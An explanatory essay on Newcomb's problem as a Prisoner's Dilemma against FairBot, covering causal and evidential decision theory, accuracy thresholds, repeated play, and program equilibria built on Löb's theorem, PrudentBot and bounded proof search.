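# Newcomb's Problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot, and How Learning Agents Reach Cooperation

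## What are Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when they are uncertain about the outcome. An agent can take one box or two, and a predictor has already decided what to put in one of the boxes by predicting the agent's choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Philosophers have noted similarities between the two puzzles since the late 1970s. The puzzles are most alike when the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's program and the players in the dilemma are also programs.

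### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated it five years later in Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with a long record of correct predictions sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the second, it put the million there. If it predicted that the agent would take both, or would let some random event decide, it left the second box empty. The being makes its prediction, then stocks the box, and then the agent chooses. The agent knows all of this. Later tellings, such as Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), make the $1,000 box transparent and the other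 opaque. This doesn't change the problem, since the agent knows what the first box holds either way.

One argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 in either case. Decision theorists say that an option *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and the principle of dominance is to choose the dominant option if there is one.

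The other argument compares expected utilities, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the being predicts correctly with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. With p = 0.99, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. The two choices are equal at p = 0.5005, as many of the magazine's readers calculated. The argument therefore favors taking one box even if the being predicts only slightly better than a coin toss, at least for an agent who values each additional dollar as much as the last.

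Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed cheating or said the set-up was impossible. Many one-boxers saw the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, which Nozick thought was an unfair reading of it. People who take both boxes expect to get $1,000, but they still think taking both is the better choice because, in their view, choosing differently could not have got them the million.

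Nozick used an example to argue that dominance can be a sound guide even where the states of the world are correlated with the agent's choice. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S had a gene that causes both a painful disease in the middle thirties and a tendency toward scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a professional baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing academic life would make it likely that S was his father, since the choice is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it.

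He did not claim that the example settles Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes the example easy may also make it different from Newcomb's problem. Robert Heppe, one of the readers who favoured taking a single box, drew the opposite comparison, saying that the situation is equivalent to one in which the human moves first and in the open. If the predictor is an alien who scans brains, it is hard to say which comparison is better. Heppe's looks much stronger when the agent is a program and the predictor has run it.

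Two theories of rational choice came out of this disagreement, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished them in 1978. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. Taking the second box cannot change a prediction the being has already made, so causal decision theorists take both boxes. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcomes one would expect given that one performs it. Since taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, evidential decision theorists take one.

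The most common objection to the causal theory is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists accept this but answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The disagreement is still open. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) introduces the problem much as Nozick did, with two lines of reasoning that both seem valid.

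### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the Prisoner's Dilemma in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Staying silent is called cooperating (C), and confessing is called defecting (D).

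The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. A player does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst of all by cooperating alone. Any numbers in that order will do. The ones used from here on are 11, 10, 1 and 0:

| | The other plays C | The other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent plays C** | 10 | 0 |
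| **The agent plays D** | 11 | 1 |

The entries are the agent's own payoffs, and each pair lists the agent's move first. Against a cooperator, the agent gets 11 by defecting (D,C) and 10 by cooperating (C,C). Against a defector, it gets 1 by defecting (D,D) and 0 by cooperating (C,D). Defection therefore dominates, and if the other player has the same payoffs, it dominates for that player too. Two players who follow the principle get 1 each, although both would get 10 by cooperating. (D,D) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

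The same table describes Newcomb's problem with $10 in place of the million in the opaque box and $1 in place of the thousand in the transparent one. The agent plays C by taking only the opaque box and D by taking both, and the predictor plays C by filling the opaque box and D by leaving it empty. The agent gets $10 if the predictor plays C, plus $1 if the agent plays D. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 11 − 10p, so expected utility favours one box when p is above 0.55. This threshold is slightly higher than with the original sums because the opaque box's prize is now ten times the sure amount instead of a thousand times.

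### What repetition changes

Flood and Dresher's subjects played a hundred rounds. In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. Whether this encourages cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know that it lasts exactly a hundred rounds, they defect in the last round as they would in a single game, because no round follows it. Their choices in the ninety-ninth round then cannot affect the hundredth, so they defect in the ninety-ninth too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Real people mostly do not play this way until the last few rounds, and researchers have written extensively about which of the argument's assumptions about rationality is to blame.

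The argument has no last round to start from if the game never ends, or if it may always go on for one more round. Theorists usually add up the endless stream of payoffs using a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one round later relative to a reward now. A payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 10γ now, and a payoff of 10 in the round after that counts as 10γ². An agent with γ near 0 cares little about anything beyond the present round, while one with γ near 1 is very patient. The mathematics is the same whether γ represents impatience or the probability that another round will take place.

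A simple opponent shows what γ does. Suppose that it cooperates until the agent first defects and defects in every round after that. (The strategy goes by the name of GRIM.) An agent that always cooperates against it collects

10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ).

An agent that always defects gets 11 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 11 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 0.1 or more. Defecting gains 1 in the first round but loses 9 in every later round, so only a very impatient agent would do it. When γ = 0.9, the total is 100 for cooperating and 20 for defecting.

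John Nash had already seen the essential point in his comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. Two players who both use GRIM are in equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and by the folk theorem, for any fraction from 0 to 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. So repetition makes cooperation possible between self-interested players, but it doesn't make cooperation the outcome they should expect.

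The reasoning from the repeated game doesn't carry over directly to Newcomb's problem. GRIM responds to moves the agent has already made, while Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of the move the agent is about to make. If the predictor gives the agent a reason to cooperate, it does so even in a single round, with no threat of later punishment. Repeating Newcomb's problem instead gives the agent a chance to learn how the predictor behaves. The discount factor then determines how much the payoff lost while experimenting matters relative to the payoffs in all later rounds.

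### Players that can read each other

In an ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses without knowing anything about the other's choice. In the 1980s, several theorists asked what happens if the players are instead computer programs that receive each other's source code before moving. The first solutions were programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against all others. Such a program never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a program that behaves the same way but is written slightly differently.

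In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible player called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can establish from the opponent's source code that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. They remark that the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exchange of source code is analogous to Newcomb's problem. FairBot works out what an agent will do and cooperates only if the agent will cooperate, much as the being in Newcomb's problem predicts an agent's choice and fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone.

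### Actions and policies

Much of the confusion about predictors comes from mixing up an agent's choice of action with its choice of policy. An action is the single move the agent makes in a round, C or D. A policy is the agent's whole rule for choosing, including any probabilities. "Always take one box" is a policy, and so is "take one box with probability 0.9". In a repeated game, a policy can also depend on what has happened so far, as GRIM does.

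When an agent's environment responds only to its actions, the agent can often ignore its policy, learn what each action yields, and pick the better one. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff also depends on the policy that Nozick's being expects the agent to follow. Suppose one agent is certain to take one box, and another tosses a coin that happens to come up for one box. Both take one box, but the first finds $10 and the second finds nothing, because the being leaves the box empty for anyone whose choice it expects to be random. So no table with a single fixed payoff for each action can be right for both agents.

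Similar situations can arise in everyday life. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose driving style other motorists come to anticipate. If motorists expect a car to always yield, they cut in before it has yielded to them in particular.

The distinction also narrows the dispute between the two decision theories. A causal theorist can agree that, before the predictor makes its forecast, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause a favourable forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a way to reconcile the two sides, although the act of leaving $1,000 behind is still irrational on the causal view. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the two theories give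 opposed advice only if the agent has ample time to think after the contents of the boxes are fixed, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. If the agent is a program that the predictor reads in advance, nearly all of its "thinking" is already in the code.

So far, the agent has known that there is a predictor, how reliable it is and what makes it fill the box, and philosophers disagree about what the agent should do with that knowledge. A learning agent starts without it. If it has taken both boxes a thousand times and received $1 each time, its experience fits a predictor that rewards one-boxers just as well as it fits a world in which the opaque box is always empty. It could occasionally take one box to find out, but these experiments are part of its policy, and a predictor that reads the policy may well leave the box empty on exactly those occasions. This raises the question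 of what such an agent will learn to do, and whether anything guarantees that it learns to take one box. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, argued in 2019 that the right kind of learner does come to cooperate.

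## In what sense is Newcomb's problem a Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot?

Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem as essentially a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player is FairBot. This is accurate for the agent, which has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and faces an opponent that cooperates only with cooperators. It fits the predictor less well, because Newcomb's problem gives the predictor no payoffs and so nothing to gain by defecting.

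### The translation

The table matches each outcome of Newcomb's problem to a pair of moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last column gives the standard game theory letter for each payoff: T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for sucker's payoff.

| The agent takes | The opaque box is | Moves | Running payoff | Nozick's sums | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both boxes | full | (D,C) | 11 | $1,001,000 | T |
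| one box | full | (C,C) | 10 | $1,000,000 | R |
| both boxes | empty | (D,D) | 1 | $1,000 | P |
| one box | empty | (C,D) | 0 | $0 | S |

A player faces a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, and both columns of payoffs are in that order. T exceeds R and P exceeds S because the transparent box always holds something. R exceeds P because the opaque box's prize is larger than the sure amount. If the transparent box held $20 and the prize were still $10, taking both boxes would be best under any decision theory.

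In the translated game, taking the transparent box adds exactly 1 whatever the predictor did, and a full opaque box adds exactly 10 whatever the agent does. The definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require this, and in other such games the gain from defecting can depend on the other player's move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

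Now suppose that the predictor is always right. It fills the box exactly when the agent takes only that box, so (D,C) and (C,D) do not occur. The agent gets 10 if it plays C and 1 if it plays D. A FairBot that could always tell what its opponent would do would leave the agent with the same two outcomes.

The actual FairBot may fall short of this, because it cooperates only if it can establish that its opponent cooperates. Suppose its method, whether proof or simulation, never mistakes a defector for a cooperator but sometimes fails to recognise a cooperator. Then (C,D) is possible, but (D,C) still isn't. A defector gets 1 for certain, while a cooperator gets 10 if FairBot recognises it and 0 otherwise. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if FairBot recognises cooperators more than one time in ten.

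### How accurate the predictor has to be

Most versions of Newcomb's problem allow the predictor to err in both directions. Let a be the probability that it is right, whichever move the agent makes. The expected payoffs are then

C: aR + (1 − a)S

D: aP + (1 − a)T

Collecting the terms in a shows that C has the higher expected payoff when

a > (T − S) / ((R − S) + (T − P)).

The running payoffs give 11/(10 + 10) = 0.55 and Nozick's sums give 1,001,000/2,000,000 = 0.5005, the same thresholds as before. In every Prisoner's Dilemma the threshold, (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)), lies between one half and 1, because R is above P and both lie between T and S, which makes R − P positive but smaller than T − S. So an expected-payoff maximiser never has a reason to cooperate if the predictor is no better than a coin toss, and always has one if the predictor is perfect. Between those extremes, the accuracy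 needed depends on the payoffs. When T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71.

The predictor can be better at recognising one kind of agent than the other. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the average of its accuracy about one-boxers and its accuracy about two-boxers is what matters. He put the threshold for this average at (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the sure amount to the prize. In the running payoffs r is 0.1, so the threshold is again 0.55. A predictor that is right about 90% of one-boxers and 25% of two-boxers averages 0.575, so it should just pass. Against it, C is worth 9 and D is worth 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5.

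But a high overall success rate is not enough. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that leaves the box empty for everyone is right 99% of the time. It is also wrong about every one-boxer, and no one has a reason to take only one box from it. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a problem that specifies only the overall success rate has no determinate answer. The statistician Radford Neal responds in *When to take one box, when to take two* by requiring the predictor to be accurate about each choice separately, which measures its skill regardless of how many people make each choice.

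### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this arithmetic and still take both boxes. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full when the agent chooses. Taking one box is worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 1, so taking both is worth 1 more for every value of q, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

The two sides disagree about whether q may vary with the agent's move. In the accuracy calculation, q is a if the agent plays C and 1 − a if it plays D. The causal theorist uses the same q for both moves, because the agent cannot affect what is in the box. Lewis, a causal theorist, would take both boxes however reliable the prediction was. Even if the predictor is perfect, he can agree that (D,C) will never occur and still maintain that an agent who found $10 in the opaque box would have had $11 by taking both.

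Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, trace the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to two incompatible probability models. One-boxers assume that P(g | y), the probability of the predictor's guess g given the agent's choice y, is fixed, and that the agent sets only P(y). Two-boxers assume that the guess and the choice are independent, so that P(y, g) = P(y)P(g). They conclude that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not specify which model applies, and that specifying one removes the paradox.

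Neal objects that a guess independent of the choice is not a prediction, so the second model leaves out the defining feature of the problem. This seems right. A causal theorist who takes both boxes would bet that the predictor foresaw it, and denies only that the choice influences the guess.

But the causal theorist's conclusion may depend on how the predictor works. Neal argues that two-boxing is right against any predictor that could exist today, and that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is right that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulated participant would be conscious too. Someone facing the boxes then could not tell whether they were real or simulated. If they are simulated, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even causal decision theory recommends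 taking one box.

Suppose a participant thinks they are equally likely to be simulated or real, and wants the real participant to have the money. Switching from D to C gains 10 if the participant is simulated and loses 1 if the participant is real, for an average gain of 4.5. Neal adds that the participant may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

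If the agent is a deterministic program, its simulated and real choices are linked because the simulator runs the same code that will later make the real choice. If both runs receive the same input, they return the same move. This argument doesn't depend on any view about consciousness.

### What the translation leaves out

The table gives only the agent's payoffs, but a Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs for two players. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition for games in which the players' payoffs differ, each player must do better by defecting whatever the other does, and both must prefer (C,C) to (D,D). Newcomb's problem meets these conditions for the agent but does not specify the predictor's preferences.

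Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, tried to infer the predictor's preferences from its behaviour. He concluded at most that it prefers the agent to get something but not everything, and doesn't care whether the agent gets the million or the thousand. Such a predictor has no reason to leave the box empty for a one-boxer. It is also indifferent between (C,C) and (D,D), so it doesn't share the agent's regret when both defect.

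Giving the predictor certain preferences can turn Newcomb's problem into a true Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel argues that only some versions qualify. In those versions, it is an equilibrium for the agent to take two boxes and the predictor to predict this, but both would prefer that the agent take one box and the predictor predict that.

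Suppose that the predictor earns 10 whenever the agent leaves the transparent box alone, and pays 1 to fill the opaque box. It gets 10 if only the agent cooperates, 9 if both do, 0 if neither does and −1 if only the predictor does. This is the order a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. But after correctly forecasting that the agent will take only the opaque box, the predictor would gain 1 by leaving that box empty. A predictor that did so would not be Newcomb's, which fills the opaque box whenever it forecasts this choice.

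When programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot may collect payoffs like any other player, but it follows a fixed rule that doesn't use them, so it won't defect to get a higher payoff. An opponent that maximised its own payoff would need a reason to cooperate, whereas FairBot only has to recognise that the agent cooperates. This is why it makes sense to specify "against FairBot" and not just say "a Prisoner's Dilemma".

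The order of moves is different too. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, while the prisoners may choose in any order as long as neither learns what the other did. Lewis thought this difference was inessential because the agent only has to be unable to influence the prediction, and making the prediction first is just one way to ensure this. Wolpert and Benford likewise find that the paradox is unchanged if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the agent chooses.

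When the agent is a program, its programmer acts before FairBot does, even if the program itself moves last. The programmer can therefore cause FairBot to cooperate by writing a program that FairBot can recognise as cooperating. A causal decision theorist can approve of writing such a program for the same reason they can approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

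Lewis argued in the other direction, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Newcomb's problem. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Each receives an opaque box containing a million dollars if and only if his partner declines the thousand. The payoffs are the same as in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem.

The remaining difference is that a prisoner gets his million if and only if the *other prisoner* declines the thousand, whereas Newcomb's agent gets it if and only if someone predicts that *he* will decline. Lewis closed this gap by arguing that nobody has to predict the agent's choice in advance, or even hold a belief about it, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that could serve to predict it. The clearest example is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of his predicament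 and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. It need not be a good one, since an average reliability just above 0.5005 is enough to make the two theories of choice disagree. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is his partner, who is in the same predicament.

If Lewis is right, a person's answers to the two puzzles should match. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers tend to get the million has the same reason to cooperate with a like-minded partner. Lewis would take the thousand in both cases. He also used the argument against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach us anything, pointing out that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

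Sobel argued in 1985 that some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems and some are not. A prisoner can be nearly certain that he and his partner will make the same choice without treating his own choice as evidence about his partner's. Suppose he is 99% sure that he will defect and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that his partner will. He is then about 98% sure that they will make the same choice. But if he were to cooperate, he would still expect his partner to defect. He expects a payoff of 0.1 from cooperating and 1.1 from defecting, so evidential and causal decision theory agree that he should defect.

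The example is sound, but Lewis's account already allowed for it. He defined reliability by what the agent expects conditional on each choice, and by that measure the partner here has an average reliability of only 0.5. Lewis said that such a case might still "legitimately be called a version of Newcomb's Problem", but he admitted that it involves no clash between conceptions of rationality. His thesis therefore survives, but it is less interesting. A Prisoner's Dilemma raises the hard question of Newcomb's problem only if each player's choice is good enough evidence about the other's, and many real dilemmas between strangers may not meet that condition.

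José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger objection in 2013. He argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players know that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But players who know this cannot consider (C,D) and (D,C) possible, and a game in which the players consider only two outcomes possible is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replied that the argument is unsound and that Lewis was right.

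The best reply to Bermúdez's objection uses the low threshold. Suppose each player thinks the other will match his move with probability 0.6. In the running payoffs, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting is worth 5, so evidential and causal theorists disagree. Each player still assigns probability 0.4 to the moves differing, so all four outcomes remain possible. The objection therefore works only for near-perfect replicas, which Lewis didn't require. But an infallible FairBot does eliminate two of the four outcomes, so an agent that knows it faces one can reach only two cells of the Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table.

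Bermúdez later argued that a prisoner chooses strategically, because he has to consider what another chooser with preferences will do, whereas Newcomb's agent faces a predictor whose behaviour is simply part of the environment. Defenders of Lewis can answer that a predictor might prefer being right to being wrong, which would make it a player of sorts. But Bermúdez's description fits FairBot well. An agent can learn how FairBot behaves as it would learn any other fact about its environment, which would be much harder if its opponent were changing strategy in response.

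Neal also thinks Lewis chose the wrong comparison. Neal likens the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma to a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem, which he devised so that everyday intuitions about cause and effect would apply more clearly. He thinks the right choice in both is the one causal decision theory recommends, which in the dilemma is to defect.

### A predictor that copies the last move

Woodward also objected that real-life Prisoner's Dilemmas are rarely played only once. If Newcomb's problem were repeated indefinitely, he argued, an agent would do better to leave the thousand every time, even with a predictor only a little better than chance. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why people disagree. He thinks two-boxers are right about a single round and one-boxers about an indefinitely repeated game, and that Nozick's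 description of the problem could be read either way.

Repetition can give a causal theorist a reason to cooperate only if the agent's present move affects what the predictor does later. The simplest way to arrange this is to have the predictor forecast each move by copying the agent's previous one. If it starts with C, this predictor is playing tit-for-tat. It predicts perfectly after the first round if the agent always makes the same move. An agent restricted to "always C" or "always D" then gets 10 in every round if it chooses "always C". If it chooses "always D", it gets 11 in the first round and then 1 in every round forever.

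The construction works even for agents that change their moves, because defecting always gains 1 now and loses 10 in the next round, when the predictor leaves the box empty. With a discount factor of γ, defecting is therefore worthwhile only if 10γ is less than 1. Over a long run, a copying predictor fills the box as often as a perfect one would, but one round late. An agent that alternates between D and C gets 11, 0, 11, 0, ... from the copying predictor and 1, 10, 1, 10, ... from the perfect one. Both average 5.5, even though the copying predictor is wrong in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent would average 2.5 against the copying predictor and 2 against the perfect one.

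The one-round delay matters to an agent that is impatient or knows when the game will end. If γ is below 0.1, the agent does best to defect against the copying predictor in every round, but against a perfect predictor it still earns 10 per round by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. If the agent instead weights all rounds equally and the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, cooperating 99 times and then defecting earns it 1,001 from the copying predictor, one more than cooperating throughout. The same strategy earns 991 from a perfect predictor. In a one-round game, the copying predictor has no earlier move to copy, so the agent gains 1 by defecting. To reward cooperation in that case, a predictor needs some way to work out the agent's move from its program.

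## How can a program predict another program's choice?

A program can predict another program's choice either by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates, or by running the other program and seeing what it does. Both methods can work even when two programs try to predict each other, although each program seems to need the other's answer before it can give its own. A theorem of logic solves this problem for proofs, and a small change to the program solves it for simulation.

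### FairBot's rule

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. A number can encode the text of a program, so PA can express and prove statements about what programs do. Barasz and colleagues use this to make FairBot's rule precise. Against an opponent X, FairBot plays C if PA proves that X plays C against FairBot, and otherwise it plays D. The rule can refer to FairBot itself because a program can reproduce its own source code.

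CooperateBot, for example, ignores its input and returns C. PA easily proves this, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot ignores its input and returns D. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that DefectBot returns C, so FairBot defects against it.

FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as PA is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true. FairBot plays C only after finding a proof in PA that the opponent plays C, and if PA is sound, the opponent does play C. In the running example, FairBot's payoff may be 1, 10 or 11, but never 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. The guarantee covers every opponent, including one written to trick FairBot.

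### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot's choice against another FairBot is much less obvious. The rule allows both programs to cooperate, each having found a proof that the other will, or both to defect, each having failed to find one. Mutual defection may seem more likely because neither program has any instruction to cooperate first.

They cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved using a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The notation □φ means "PA proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. In other words, PA can show that a proof of a statement would guarantee its truth only if PA can prove the statement.

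Löb's theorem is surprising because "if PA proves it, it is true" sounds safe to say about any statement. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. If PA could prove merely that a proof of the hypothesis would make it true, then by Löb's theorem PA could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

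Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that adding "φ is false" to PA produces no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in PA, so PA proves φ.

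To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof that the other program cooperates is exactly what makes each FairBot cooperate.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B. By step 1, both A and B then hold.
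3. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both play C. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do FairBots that use different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common. This is a large improvement on programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

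The argument also doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players, as Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, points out in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 49). If we swap the labels, so that each program defects when it can prove that the other defects and otherwise cooperates, the same proof shows that two such programs defect against each other. FairBots reach the better outcome because their author chose to make them search for proofs of cooperation.

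### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's main weakness to be that it cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 10 when it could have had 11 at no risk. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects and gets 11. PrudentBot is still unexploitable, since it too needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

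PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to recognise other conditional cooperators, such as FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA lacks this proof also shows that PA is consistent. PA cannot show this, but PA+1 can in one line. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against copies of itself.

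Oesterheld isn't sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is much of a loss. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, defecting is clearly better. But a strategic opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. With the running payoffs, defecting against CooperateBot raises a player's payoff by 1, while losing the other program's cooperation lowers it by 10, so defecting is better only if CooperateBot is more than ten times as likely as the other program.

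PrudentBot would make a poor predictor for Newcomb's problem. The predictor is supposed to fill the box for anyone it expects to take only one box, whatever their reasons. FairBot does this, but PrudentBot would leave the box empty for the simplest one-boxer, CooperateBot, which always takes one box.

### Searching for proofs of limited length

A computer can't run FairBot as defined so far. No algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given statement, so FairBot might search forever. One remedy is to have it consider only proofs shorter than k characters and defect if it finds none. This program still cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough to allow the very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

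Two copies with a limit of k on proof length cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of bounded length. The limits don't have to be equal, as long as both are large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, because they expected each program to search for a proof about the other until it reached the limit and then defect. His more general result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, if the length of proof they will consider grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

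Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since rebuilt the theory of such length-limited programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, they state that dependence in the checked theorem. The logic behind bounded FairBots is therefore reliable, although checking it doesn't make the programs' search for proofs any faster.

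As Newcomb's predictor, a bounded FairBot would leave the box empty for a one-boxer whose code is so complicated that the shortest proof that it one-boxes exceeds the limit. This failure could be common. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. To get the $10 from such a predictor, an agent has to one-box and be easy to recognise as a one-boxer.

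### Other definitions of FairBot

Several people have arrived at FairBot in different ways. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates whenever the program's own cooperation is provable. This rule is based on a lemma by James Payor and makes mutual cooperation easier to prove. Let x be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The program then cooperates exactly when PA proves □x → x, and three steps show that it cooperates.

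1. Suppose that x is provable. Then the weaker statement □x → x is provable too, and the program cooperates. So □x → x holds.
2. PA can carry out step 1 for itself, so PA proves □x → x.
3. This is the proof that the program is looking for, so it cooperates.

The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem. But in July 2026 the post's author announced that the program was just the original FairBot. One can check this directly. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it also proves any "if … then the opponent cooperates", so the new program cooperates whenever FairBot's condition holds. Conversely, if the new program cooperates, PA has proved the conditional. PA can verify that proof, so it proves that the program's cooperation is provable. This is the "if" part of the conditional, so PA also proves that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's condition.

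Coincidences of this kind prompted another post. *Is there only one FairBot?* considers programs that decide purely by what PA can prove about the opponent's move against them, and asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable one that cooperates with itself. A reader who had worked on the question with the language model Claude replied that it is if the programs can check only what is provable, but not if they can also check what is provably provable.

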